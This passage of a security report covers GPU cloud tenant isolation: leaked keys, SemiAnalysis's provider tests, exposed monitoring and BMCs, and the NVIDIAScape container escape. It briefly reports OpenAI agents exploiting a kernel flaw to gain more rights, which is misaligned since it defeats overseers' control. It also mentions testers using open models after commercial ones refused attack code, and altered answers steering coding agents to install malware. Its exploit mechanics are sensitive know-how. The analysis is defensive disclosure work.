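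Wiz also traced what happened to two companies' keys after a breach at one of these platforms. In both cases, someone tested the key within 30 minutes by sending a single request from a home internet address that was being used to test several organisations' keys at once. The first key was then used for between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, somebody used it to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours. The second key, which had restrictions, reappeared after seven days, apparently in a reseller's pool. One address used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, or 36 a second, and more than a million succeeded. The two thefts together used more than $100,000 of AI services at list prices.

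A one-hour token might have passed the first test, but it would have expired days before the heavy use began. The platform can't set an expiry on the keys it stores. Fireworks warned customers that deleting a key from its platform doesn't invalidate the key, so they must revoke it at the service that issued it.

### Moore's test credentials

Customers can lose secrets even if they never store them on a platform. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested this by sending AI services nearly two million requests containing unique test credentials, web addresses and links to private code repositories. Each secret appeared in only one request to one provider, so any later use of it could be traced to a particular route. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* relays the results from Ars Technica.

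Moore found signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers. People he hadn't given the secrets to used hundreds of his AWS test keys, some within hours of the request. They checked what the keys could open, including file storage and two AWS services that store passwords and settings. They also tried to activate AI models and create new users to keep their access. In total, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with the keys.

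Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Moore concluded that somebody was copying data where requests enter the provider's infrastructure. Securing the GPU server that runs the model would not have protected those prompts.

A reused key proves that somebody obtained the prompt, but not whether it got out through an outside attacker, an employee or a leaked log. To find out whether hosts or resellers had exposed the prompts, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets people later used. He concluded that certain resellers had logged prompts and passed them to people who used the credentials.

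Moore also saw systems at a Chinese AI laboratory open the secret web addresses in his prompts. They did so for more than half of the requests he sent to the laboratory's models from July to October, and for about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection. They also did this when he reached the models through some US hosting providers. An automated system can open a link without anyone storing the prompt, so this is weaker evidence than the reused AWS keys. But it shows that customers who chose a US host couldn't assume their requests stayed there.

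Moore advises organisations to run models on their own infrastructure where possible, and otherwise to deal directly with a major provider. Both options avoid the resellers. But if an organisation's own infrastructure is a rented GPU node, the node's provider may still have a key to it.

### Access only on request

Providers can replace permanent keys with access that someone has to approve each time. In the spot job, an engineer at the cloud provider would request access to a specific node and give a reason. If the company agreed, the company's signing authority would issue an SSH certificate that expires after an hour. The nodes would accept certificates only from this authority. With this system, Brev would have had no permanent private keys that a breach could expose.

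An intruder who takes over a signing authority run by the provider can issue certificates for every customer's machines. If each customer runs its own authority, the intruder has to break into each one, but the provider has to wait for the customer's approval before logging in to make a repair. The wait matters little for spot jobs, because the provider can replace a faulty node without logging in. On a reserved cluster, though, staff may need to examine an intermittent fault while the job is running, so the customer needs someone available at night to approve access. Automatic approval for reading temperatures and error counts would avoid most of these requests.

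After the breaches, Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary high-level permissions and made it harder to create unauthorized credentials, according to Cybernews. These steps limit what a thief can do with one employee's login. Customers have to trust Fireworks to keep these protections in place, because they can't easily check.

### Encryption keys and logs that the customer controls

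A customer can encrypt its files before they reach the provider and keep the decryption key in its own system, which releases the key only to approved jobs. An intruder who copies the provider's storage or an old disk then cannot read the files. If Notion had encrypted its transcripts this way, it could have withheld the key on 3 November and so protected any copies already made, which deleting the originals did not do.

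Encryption doesn't protect data while a job is using it. A GPU has to work on readable data, so the key or the decrypted files are in the node's memory, where an intruder with root access can find them. The unauthorized workload on Fireworks' machines might have read them. Prompts sent to a hosted model also have to be decrypted before the model can process them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this exposure by keeping work in hardware-protected memory that the operator can't read.

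Logs can show a customer when the provider's staff or tools entered its machines. With a complete record, Brev's customers could have checked each login between 4 and 20 October themselves. The machines have to send the record to a separate system immediately, because an intruder with root access can erase local logs, as happened on the European supercomputers in 2020. Logs don't stop a theft that takes seven minutes, but a company can use them to work out which data it has lost and which credentials to replace.

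Moore's method could supplement the logs. A customer can leave a test credential on each rented machine. The credential gives no access to anything, but using it triggers an alarm. If each machine has a different credential, the alarm also identifies the machine it came from. An intruder who takes only the model won't trigger the alarm, but the thieves in the October breaches were looking for credentials like these.

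### The terms that large laboratories demand

Frontier laboratories don't accept the usual arrangement. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent bare metal, generally limit the neocloud's staff to read-only access, and insist on zero trust, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the network. The security chiefs of newer AI laboratories are also starting to join contract negotiations.

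These terms would have helped against a key like the one on the tested cluster, because the provider would have no root login for an attacker to steal. The contract still has to specify what "read-only" covers. A provider can find most failing hardware by reading temperatures and error counts, but if it can also read files, it can copy a model. The laboratories can demand such terms because their contracts are worth billions of dollars. A company that rents 16 nodes for ten days usually has to accept the provider's standard terms, but it can ask who has root access and choose another provider if it isn't satisfied with the answer.

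Terms agreed with one provider may not bind the companies it relies on. Notion was a customer of Fireworks, but the intruders in the second breach got in through a cloud company that Fireworks had hired. To prevent this by contract, Notion would have had to require Fireworks to impose the same restrictions on its suppliers, or to keep Notion's data off machines those suppliers could enter.

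## Tests of 25 GPU cloud providers in 2026

Customers usually have to trust what a provider tells them about how it keeps tenants apart. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested this separation on 32 clusters at 25 providers, using the access that any customer gets. At one provider, they broke into a second tenant's environment, which they also owned. At another, they could read monitoring data about every customer, including a national intelligence agency.

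### How the testers worked

The tests were part of ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds. The providers supplied the clusters, and the testers logged in as ordinary tenants. They compared the installed software versions with those that fixed known flaws. They also looked for wrong settings, for example by listing the machines they could see on the network. They interviewed providers and their customers about things a tenant can't observe, such as how a provider updates firmware.

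The testers reported only vulnerabilities that were already public, some for more than three years, and didn't search for new ones. The strongest commercial AI models often refused to help with the attack programs, so the testers wrote most of the code by hand or with freely available models, as an attacker could.

The testers told each provider how to reproduce and repair the faults, and gave it 90 days to fix them. Every provider met the deadline, although in some cases the testers had only the provider's written assurance of this. When a provider didn't respond or became confrontational, the testers informed its customers and investors. An outsider without that leverage may find it harder to get a fault repaired. The analysts know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays people for reporting security flaws.

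These tests can't show how common each fault is. The article's title claims that most neoclouds are bad at security, but the analysts don't say how many providers had each fault and rarely name the providers. The sample also wasn't random. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* lists 84 providers in its November 2025 ratings and invites others to apply. Providers confident of their security may be more willing to take part, which would make the sample more secure than the market. But a cluster that a provider assembles quickly for testers may be less secure than the ones it sells.

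SemiAnalysis also has commercial interests, since it offers licences for its ratings and used the article to promote the next edition. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) stated in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that client payments don't affect the ratings. The individual findings are better supported than the article's title, because providers repaired the faults and a software company confirmed one of the worst.

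### A control plane shared between tenants

In Kubernetes, the control plane consists mainly of an API server that receives instructions, a database that records the cluster's state, and the scheduler. An agent called the kubelet starts and stops containers on every node. If several customers share these parts, only the provider's rules keep one customer away from another's jobs.

One provider used vCluster, free software that gives each customer what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. vCluster can either give each customer their own machines (private nodes) or run all customers' containers on the machines of one underlying cluster (shared nodes). The provider chose shared nodes, although vCluster's documentation advises against this for customers who need strong separation.

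The testers first noticed that they could see the names of other tenants' namespaces, the sections into which Kubernetes divides a cluster. They could also see that tenants were sharing machines, and that the provider wasn't reinstalling them in between. They looked further and found three more faults:

- All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the program that manages NVIDIA's drivers on every node.
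- The provider didn't properly enforce a default-deny network rule, which blocks all connections between containers except those somebody has allowed. Without such a rule, Kubernetes lets containers connect to each other freely.
- The kubelet on every node had a public internet address.

These faults offered three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials or run code in its environment. The testers built an attack using one of them in an afternoon. The provider then set up a second tenant for them, and they ran code in it from their first tenant, which proved that the boundary between tenants had failed. They report no sign that a criminal had crossed it.

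One of the real tenants sold access to open AI models, both directly and through the marketplace OpenRouter. The analysts say any other tenant could have used a trivial attack to read its users' personal information. They also argue that an attacker might have changed the models' answers. Some programmers let a coding agent run commands without approval, so an altered answer could have led the agent to install malware on their computers. The malware scenario is an inference, as the testers don't report changing anyone's answers.

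The provider repaired the cluster only after months and several reminders, mostly by installing a modern version of vCluster and following its recommendations. vCluster, the company behind the software, accepts the findings in its reply, *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), and blames the provider's configuration. It says it helped the provider move to a safer design before the original article appeared.

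In its reply, the company also explains why a separate control plane isn't enough. Tenants who share nodes each get their own control plane, but their containers still run side by side, so someone who escapes from a container can reach the other tenants on that node. Private nodes prevent this, though the company adds that each tenant's nodes must also be on a separate network.

This advice helps to sell the company's products. vCluster's *The Platform Layer That Upgrades Your ClusterMAX™ Score* tells providers that a better rating wins customers and that the criteria mention vCluster by name. But providers need separate machines whichever company's software they buy. The neocloud CoreWeave also once used vCluster with shared nodes. To get stronger separation, it built its own Kubernetes service, which took a big team several years. vCluster's private nodes became generally available only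 in August 2025, so providers that designed their services before then didn't have this easier option.

### A monitoring key with access to every tenant

Many clusters use Prometheus to collect measurements and Grafana to display them as charts. At one provider, the testers' Grafana dashboard showed their own four nodes and one that belonged to somebody else. They reported the mistake, and the provider corrected the display.

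The dashboard still used a Prometheus key that gave access to every tenant's logs and metrics. Only the dashboard's settings limited what each customer saw. When the testers used the key to query Prometheus directly, they got data about all the other tenants, including banks, telecoms companies, research institutions and the intelligence agency of the country where they were testing. The provider fixed this within a week, and the testers confirmed the fix.

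The data included how busy each GPU was, how much each directory held, the names of projects, and how many requests each inference service received, but not customers' files or models. A competitor could use this to learn how much business a customer had. The testers could also see the customers of companies that resold the provider's GPUs.

An intruder could also use the data to choose the next target. The data included measurements from the provider's firewalls and switches, and revealed other tenants' servers running Cockpit, a web tool for administering Linux machines. The testers thought a known flaw might affect these servers but didn't try to exploit it because the servers weren't theirs.

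To prevent this, Prometheus or a program in front of it has to check which tenant a key belongs to before it returns any data. A mistake in the dashboard would then produce an empty chart instead of another customer's measurements.

### InfiniBand partition keys

The network that joins GPUs during training needs its own separation. Ethernet networks often use VLANs, which divide one physical network into several virtual ones, while InfiniBand networks use partitions. A program called the subnet manager decides which partitions each network card belongs to, and every packet carries its partition's number, called the partition key. The key doesn't encrypt the packet, but according to NVIDIA's security guidelines, the receiving card or its neighbouring switch discards any packet whose key doesn't match its list.

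A partition key has 16 bits. The first gives the type of membership, 1 for full and 0 for limited, and the other 15 identify the partition. Two limited members can't exchange packets with each other, but a full member can exchange packets with everyone in the partition. Each InfiniBand network also has a default partition, through which the subnet manager and other services reach the machines. Its key has two forms, here in hexadecimal and binary:

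0x7FFF = 0111 1111 1111 1111 (limited member)

0xFFFF = 1111 1111 1111 1111 (full member)

Oracle, which rents out bare-metal InfiniBand clusters, makes each machine a full member of its customer's partition and only a limited member of the default partition. The machine can then reach the customer's other machines and the subnet manager, but not other tenants' machines. Nanos and colleagues found two clusters that were configured differently.

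| Cluster | Customer's partition | Default partition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's design | Full member | Limited member | Machines reach only their own cluster and the subnet manager |
| First faulty cluster | New key assigned | Full-member key still active | 532 hostnames and endpoints visible |
| Second faulty cluster | Full member | Full member | 80 nodes visible, but the testers' own four couldn't exchange test messages |

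On the first cluster, the provider had also misconfigured the separate key that protects the subnet administrator, a directory service that works alongside the subnet manager. The testers queried this service, and the hostnames it returned revealed other customers and internal partitions. They stopped there, having used only a standard package of diagnostic tools.

Learning a machine's name is much less serious than reading its memory. InfiniBand requires another key before one machine can read or write another's memory, and the testers don't report bypassing this check. But a full member of the default partition can send packets to every machine in it, so an attacker would have one fewer barrier.

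The second cluster also lacked a management key. Such a key prevents unauthorised changes to the settings of switches and network cards and, depending on its protection level, can also prevent others from reading them. The missing key may explain the 80 visible nodes better than the wrong partition does. According to NVIDIA's guidelines, subnet management packets are exempt from partition checks, and ibnetdiscover, one of the tools the testers used, maps a network with these packets. Correct partitions alone would therefore probably not have hidden the nodes. The provider would also have needed a management key at a strict protection level, or a setting in the network cards that blocks tenants from sending such packets.

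The provider said it hadn't finished preparing this cluster for production and had left out the management key in its rush to hand over the machines. This was also the cluster where a single key from the provider opened every node.

In April 2026, a provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a sentence in an earlier edition of its ratings that mentioned visible endpoints on the provider's network. The team said the wording could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the month of the test from December to November 2025. The finding, probably the one with 532 endpoints, is therefore older than the tests of April to July.

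Partitions work only if the subnet manager identifies each machine correctly. It identifies each network card by a hardware number. Oracle found that anyone with root access to the machine, which bare-metal customers normally have, could change this number, although NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes it as nearly impossible to fake. An attacker could therefore impersonate another customer's card. At best, the subnet manager would detect the duplicate and disconnect both customers' cards.

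Oracle therefore records the numbers in the factory and gives the subnet manager a map of which card belongs at which port, so that the manager can disconnect only the impostor. NVIDIA's guidelines recommend such a map. Oracle also gives every device its own management key and replaces these keys daily.

In a 2026 announcement, NVIDIA acknowledges that operators underuse InfiniBand's security features because fewer people understand them than Ethernet's. NVIDIA now offers ready-made profiles that set the keys automatically. Two of these are for multi-tenant clouds, and only the stricter one turns on all the management keys. A provider that chose the simpler one might have correct partitions and still let tenants map its network.

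### GPU servers that anyone could monitor

The testers needed an account with each provider, but Lava, a security company, needed only an internet connection to find servers that exposed data about their GPUs. The servers ran DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program that puts this data on a web page for the monitoring tool Prometheus to collect. In four scans from March to May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone could open this page without a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*.

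The servers, which belonged to nearly 300 organisations, reported more than 12,000 different GPUs. Because this total combines four scans, fewer GPUs may have been visible at any one time. Lava estimated that the hardware was worth $100 million, or about $8,300 per GPU. An H100 costs at least $30,000, so most of the GPUs were probably cheaper models.

The page lists each GPU's model, unique number, temperature, memory use, power use and any errors. Someone who checked it regularly could work out when a company was training a model and which machines were often idle. A cryptocurrency miner might prefer the idle ones because nobody would notice work slowing down.

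A related program, Node Exporter, publishes details of the server itself. Lava found it exposed on 12,096 hosts with InfiniBand or similar fast network cards. One page was enough to identify a particular Dell server, its operating system and the firmware versions of its network card. An attacker can look up the known flaws in those versions instead of trying one attack after another.

On about a quarter of the servers with an exposed DCGM Exporter, strangers could also open diagnostic pages meant for programmers. Enough simultaneous requests to these pages could crash the exporter and might slow down a training job. Lava first assumed the operators had made a mistake, but then found the same pages in NVIDIA's unmodified software. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 and fixed it. In current versions, the pages are off by default.

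Trend Micro's *Observability Exposed* explains that these pages lack a password partly because Prometheus's security guidelines don't treat measurements as secret. This makes sense on a private network, but Aqua Security had already counted more than 336,000 Prometheus servers and exporters exposed to the internet, on machines of all kinds.

A flaw in AMD's equivalent program allowed a stranger to change a GPU's configuration. AMD considered the practical risk much lower than it first appeared, because modern data centres typically have strict network controls. Lava's scans suggest that many GPU server operators don't have these controls.

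Customers are partly responsible for the exposed pages, because those who rent a machine with root access can install an exporter and open it to the internet. Lava traced the largest group to the neocloud Voltage Park, with 672 hosts exposing Node Exporter and 71 exposing DCGM Exporter. Voltage Park replied that customers had installed all of the DCGM Exporters and most of the Node Exporters, and it contacted the affected customers.

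In the hypothetical spot job, an exporter in the machine image would start on all 116 machines. The company should configure it to accept connections only from a private address. If the company forgets, the provider can still prevent exposure by blocking incoming connections unless a customer asks for them. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's technology chief blames haste on both sides. Lava gains business from such warnings, but NVIDIA confirmed the flaw and Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had installed the exporters.

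An exposed BMC is more dangerous than an exposed chart, because an intruder can use it to control the server. In a separate study of BMCs on the internet, Lava found that about one in six had an account with an empty username and a weak password. Many BMCs also send a scrambled form of the password to anyone who starts to log in, and an attacker can test guesses against it on another computer. The manufacturer Supermicro gives each server a unique factory password of ten capital letters:

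26¹⁰ ≈ 141 trillion possible passwords

Eight GPUs could try every candidate password in about an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). One rented node is therefore enough to crack another's password.

### Preparing a cluster for a new tenant

Suppose a neocloud is preparing 16 reserved nodes for a new customer. It could avoid the faults that Lava and SemiAnalysis found as follows:

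1. It gives the customer a separate Kubernetes control plane and runs no other tenant's work on the 16 nodes.
2. It connects the nodes and their storage to a private network and blocks incoming connections by default. NVIDIA's *Performance Requirements* also recommends separate networks for the control plane and the worker machines.
3. It puts the BMCs on a network that tenants can't reach, along with the management ports of the switches and of any data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processor and operating system. The kubelets accept connections only from the customer's control plane.
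4. It makes the nodes full members of a new InfiniBand partition and limited members of the default one, and sets a management key for each device.
5. It gives the customer's dashboard a key to that customer's measurements only.
6. It tries to reach the new nodes from a test tenant on the same infrastructure, by every route it can think of, and hands them over only if all attempts fail.

Reserving whole nodes is expensive for small customers, but most of the other steps mainly take staff time. The provider should repeat the last step after every significant change. Partition membership changes whenever a machine moves to another customer, so Oracle regularly compares its own records with the subnet manager's.

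The provider also has to keep the software up to date. Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful of providers automatically watched for new security notices. Most of the others updated on a fixed schedule, once a month or less often. Even Microsoft's Azure, which passed several of the checks, had an outdated NVIDIA driver in the Slurm and Kubernetes environment the analysts tested. NVIDIA runs a programme that tells providers about flaws before publication so they can have the updates ready.

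The analysts consider monthly updates too slow now that AI models can help turn a published description of a flaw into an attack. Their own statistics only partly support this, because the number of published flaws had risen across NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole but not clearly in the core software they use for testing, such as NVIDIA's driver, Kubernetes and Docker. But these counts don't measure how quickly attackers use a flaw once it is public, so faster updates may still be necessary.

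Updates wouldn't have fixed the problems with the monitoring key or the partition keys, which were configuration mistakes. The analysts therefore advise providers to design their systems so that no single mistake exposes other tenants. In several tests, a program escaped its container but was still inside a virtual machine that separated it from other customers.

A second barrier helps less if the same carelessness weakens both. If three protections were each missing at one provider in 20, independently of each other, all three would be missing at only one in 8,000. Yet among 25 providers, the testers found one with outdated software, weak network rules and exposed kubelets, so a customer who finds one such fault has good reason to look for others. Standard tools can list the machines visible on the InfiniBand network in minutes. The customer can also ask whether the provider's last penetration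 test, a commissioned attempt to break in, covered that network. Such coverage is one of the ClusterMAX criteria.

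## NVIDIAScape: how a container reached the host

In several of the 2026 tests, SemiAnalysis's testers escaped from a container through a flaw that NVIDIA had fixed in July 2025. Wiz, which found the flaw, named it NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266). It was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, open-source software that gives containers access to GPUs. Anyone who could start their own container on a vulnerable server could take control of it.

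### Why a GPU container needs a privileged helper

An ordinary container brings its own files and needs little from the host except the shared kernel, which hides other programs and the server's devices from it. A container that uses a GPU also needs driver files that match the part of the GPU's driver running in the host's kernel. Whoever builds the container image can't know which driver version each server will have, so a program on the host has to add the right files when the container starts.

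The toolkit does this. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* and an analysis by Wiz describe the usual sequence with Docker, a common program for running containers:

1. Docker writes a description of the new container and passes it to the toolkit.
2. The toolkit adds a hook, an instruction to run one of its own programs during startup, and hands the description to runC, the program that creates the container.
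3. runC creates the container but doesn't start the customer's program yet. It runs the hook first.
4. The hook looks up which GPUs the customer should get, and connects those GPUs and the host's driver files to the container.
5. runC applies the remaining security limits and starts the customer's program.

The fourth step is risky because the hook runs on the host as root, works on files the customer chose, and does so before all of the container's limits are in force. An error in the hook may let the customer act on the host.

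### How a customer's settings reached a root program

Besides files, a container image contains environment variables meant for the programs inside the container. But Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one type of hook also inherits these variables unless its developer prevents it. NVIDIA used this type of hook to handle compatibility between the container's NVIDIA software and the host's driver, and hadn't blocked the variables.

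On Linux, an environment variable can make a program load additional code when it starts. The helper took this variable from the container image and could also read the image's files, so a customer could supply both the variable and the code. The code ran as root on the host before the customer's own program started. Wiz defined such an image in only three lines.

Wiz demonstrated the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and earned $30,000 for it, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA released a fix on 15 July, and Wiz published the method two days later. Operators who couldn't update in that time could switch off the compatibility helper.

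NVIDIA rated NVIDIAScape's severity 9.0 out of 10. Its bulletin, reprinted in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), lists all toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected and 1.17.8 as the fixed version. On Kubernetes clusters, administrators often install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which had to be updated to version 25.3.1.

An attack on this flaw arrives in a container image that somebody runs, so closing a server to the internet doesn't prevent it, though that would have protected Ray's users. On a shared service, the attacker can be a customer. Elsewhere, an attacker could publish a useful-looking image and wait for an employee to download it.

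### What the 37% estimate measures

SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that Wiz analysed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and predicted that about 37% could be vulnerable. The figure is best read as a measure of how widespread the software was. A company that ran only its own images on its own machines would count as much as a service that ran strangers' containers side by side, although the company's risk was much smaller. The estimate also doesn't show what share of GPU servers were vulnerable or how many were attacked.

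On 18 July 2025 the US agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). Wiz had explained the method only a day earlier, so the entry is little evidence of whether attackers used it in the months that followed.

### CVE-2024-0132 and its incomplete repair

The toolkit had a serious flaw before NVIDIAScape. While studying the AI services Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, Wiz's researchers noticed that providers often ran different customers' models in containers that shared a GPU. They began investigating whether customers could read one another's data through the GPU, but found the toolkit an easier target. Wiz reported the flaw, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September.

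The toolkit's mistake was to check a list of file locations inside the container before mounting the files one at a time. A customer could arrange the files so that mounting one of them changed where the next location led. Because the check was already over, this could make the toolkit mount the host's entire file system in the container. The customer could only read the host's files, but could still send commands to Docker, which runs as root, and so take over the server.

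NVIDIA's security team then realised that the fix was incomplete. Wiz withheld the technical details until NVIDIA had fixed the remaining vulnerability, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4. That version was still vulnerable if an operator had enabled one optional feature, according to Trend Micro research reported by The Hacker News (2025).

| Flaw | Made public | Severity | Repaired in toolkit version |
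|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 or 9.0, depending on the report | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

Switching configurations did not protect operators from both flaws. The toolkit can also connect GPUs through the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe devices to containers, and CVE-2024-0132 did not affect operators who used it. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, NVIDIAScape affected only CDI users, so an operator who had adopted CDI because of the 2024 flaw and then stopped updating would have been vulnerable to the 2025 one.

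Extra protection around the container didn't reliably help either. Google's gVisor handles many of a container's requests itself so that they don't reach the host's kernel directly. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 let a container under gVisor reach the host's files, although on some systems an attacker had to modify the attack to take over the server from there. The toolkit's error occurred outside the container, where gVisor couldn't intervene.

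### What Wiz reached at Replicate and DigitalOcean

Wiz tried the 2024 flaw on commercial services before it became public. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes the findings from two of them.

Replicate lets customers upload AI models and run them on its GPUs. The researchers uploaded a malicious model, escaped from its container and searched the host's files. They found the password to a central database that passed users' prompts to the models and returned the answers. An attacker with that password could have read and interfered with the prompts and answers of other customers' public and private models.

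At Paperspace, DigitalOcean's GPU service, the host's files included credentials for the Kubernetes cluster, which had more than 700 nodes. The slides list customers' secrets, source code and models as accessible. To demonstrate this, they show the researchers looking up a secret that belonged to their own test container rather than to another customer.

In both cases, the escape gave the researchers access to only one server. They then reached other customers' data using credentials the provider had left on that server. If Replicate had given each server access only to the requests for its own models, the same escape would have exposed far fewer prompts. Wiz reported the problems and worked with both companies to fix them.

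### The flaw in 2026, and newer ones

NVIDIAScape had been public for nine months when SemiAnalysis began its tests in April 2026. Nanos and colleagues used a container image with harmless code that only recorded whether the toolkit had run it as root, which happened at several providers. The "host" on which the code ran was itself a virtual machine, and they didn't try to break out of it. Their results therefore show that the container boundary failed at those providers, but not whether the virtual machine would have stopped an attacker.

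The virtual machine helped where gVisor hadn't because it enclosed the toolkit as well as the container. Exploiting the toolkit's flaw therefore gave an attacker root on the virtual machine, which ideally held only one customer's work. If a provider puts several customers' containers into one virtual machine, an escape exposes all of them.

On 1 July 2026, while the tests were still running, NVIDIA disclosed another flaw in the toolkit. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, the toolkit again checked something that an attacker could change before the toolkit used it. The flaw is harder to exploit than NVIDIAScape, but Red Hat knew of no satisfactory workaround, so operators had to install version 1.19.1. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists no known exploitation on the day of publication.

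Other programs can fail in the same way as the toolkit. Docker itself had a flaw in 2026, CVE-2026-41567, that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host when somebody used Docker's copy command. One provider in SemiAnalysis's tests still had an affected version. The shared kernel is another weak point. OpenAI said that in July 2026 its agents used a recent, public Linux kernel flaw to gain more rights in its research environment. It didn't name the flaw, but Nanos and colleagues guess it was CVE-2026-46300, known as Fragnesia.

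### Containers, virtual machines and bare metal compared

A provider that separates its customers with virtual machines also has to decide how to give each machine a GPU. It can divide one GPU among several machines, giving each a smaller virtual GPU, or assign a whole GPU to one machine, which is called passthrough.

| Each customer gets | What customers on one server share | What one escape from a container exposes | Speed and use of hardware |
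|---|---|---|---|
| A container | Kernel, driver, toolkit and often the GPU | Every customer's work on the server, and the server's credentials | Starts fastest; easiest to keep GPUs busy |
| A container in a virtual machine, with part of a GPU | Hypervisor, the host's GPU driver and the GPU | That customer's virtual machine | Some overhead; several customers can use one GPU |
| A virtual machine with whole GPUs | Hypervisor and the server's internal connections | That customer's virtual machine | GPU runs at nearly full speed, but nobody else can use it when it is idle |
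| Bare metal | Nothing at the same time, apart from networks, storage and management systems outside it | That customer's server | No virtualization overhead; the smallest unit is a whole server |

Hypervisors have flaws too, but an intruder in a container needs a hypervisor flaw as well as a container flaw. A customer who rents a virtual machine already has root access inside it and needs only the hypervisor flaw. Nanos and colleagues therefore also call it bad design to separate customers only with virtual machines, though less serious than relying on containers alone. Customers who share a GPU may also learn about each other through the chip.

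Suppose eight small customers each keep one GPU busy for a quarter of the time. The number of GPUs they need depends on what the provider gives them:

Containers that take turns: 8 × 0.25 = 2 GPUs

A virtual machine with its own GPU for each customer: 8 × 1 = 8 GPUs

A bare-metal server for each customer: 8 × 8 = 64 GPUs

At $5 per GPU-hour, that is $10, $40 or $320 an hour for the same work. The $10 figure assumes perfect scheduling, which no provider achieves, but the differences are why services for small customers are tempted to rely on containers. Large training jobs can use bare metal without leaving GPUs idle, as with the invented spot job, which uses all eight GPUs on each of its 16 nodes. Frontier laboratories, which rent thousands of GPUs, can therefore get the stronger separation at little extra cost.

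A virtual machine protects other tenants better than it protects the customer using it. In the spot job, the team may run a downloaded data-processing tool in a container that can't reach the metadata service. If the tool is malicious and escapes the container, it can take the job's storage token and read the customer records, although no other tenant is affected.

The team may also have to fix the toolkit itself, because it is part of the machine image from which the team's nodes start. If that image dates from June 2025 and nobody has updated it, each of the 100 replacement nodes will again be vulnerable to NVIDIAScape.

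### What it took Fly.io to assign GPUs to virtual machines

Fly.io is a cloud company that runs each customer's container in a separate virtual machine. In 2022 it set out to offer GPUs the same way, to customers it had no reason to trust. In February 2025 it described the difficulties in *We Were Wrong About GPUs*.

NVIDIA had recommended that Fly.io run an ordinary Kubernetes cluster. Fly.io could have launched very quickly this way, but its GPU customers would have shared one Linux kernel. Five months after Fly.io's post, Wiz disclosed NVIDIAScape, a vulnerability that could let a customer escape from a container on this kind of cluster.

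The company's security team had good reason to fear GPUs. A GPU reads and writes the server's memory directly, exchanges data with other GPUs and runs whatever calculations the customer gives it. A hypervisor can't inspect every transfer, so it relies on a part of the server called the IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can reach.

Devices in a server can also send data directly to each other, and this traffic may bypass the IOMMU unless the operator configures the connections correctly. Braun (2025) discussed attacks by this route in *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io*, and reported that data centre technicians had installed NVLink cables between GPUs without authorisation. Two customers renting GPUs joined by such a cable could have had a connection that the hypervisor didn't control.

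Fly.io put its GPUs in separate servers so that a successful attacker wouldn't find ordinary customers' programs there. Only GPU customers could use these servers, so they sat idle much more than the others and were less cost-effective. Fly.io also paid two outside companies, Atredis and Tetrel, for large security assessments.

The software caused more delay than the assessments. Fly.io's virtual machines start within milliseconds because they use a very small hypervisor. NVIDIA's drivers were made for conventional hypervisors such as VMware. Fly.io managed to assign whole GPUs using a different small hypervisor, but it also wanted to sell fractions of a GPU to developers with little money. Its engineers spent months trying to make fractional GPUs work, and at one point edited NVIDIA's driver files so that the driver would treat their hypervisor as QEMU, a more common one, but they never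 succeeded.

Even with NVIDIA's hardware partitions (MIG), Fly.io had to choose between strong separation and cheap fractions of a GPU. Its hypervisor could assign a partition to a virtual machine only if the partition appeared as a separate device in the server. As far as the engineers could tell, MIG only provided an identifier for use through the host's driver.

Fly.io doubts that this caused the product to fail. Most developers wanted to send prompts to a finished language model, not rent a GPU, and those doing serious AI work wanted clusters of H100s. The company estimated that its security concerns had delayed it by a couple of months, and was glad not to have weakened the separation between customers for a product that failed for other reasons. It later told customers that the GPU service would end on 31 July 2026, according to *GPU migration*, a thread on its forum.

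## Machines passed from one customer to the next

A customer who rents a bare-metal server doesn't share a kernel or hypervisor with other customers, but another customer may have had full control of the same server the day before. The provider normally installs a fresh operating system between customers. This doesn't replace the software or clear the storage on the smaller computers inside the server, such as the BMC and the DPU. The next customer may therefore be able to read data the last one left behind. A malicious customer may also leave altered software that spies on the next one.

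### What a new operating system leaves in place

An installer usually writes only to the system disk. A GPU node often has several more disks, on which jobs keep copies of their training data. (Network disks and snapshots stay in the customer's own account, so erasing the server doesn't affect them.)

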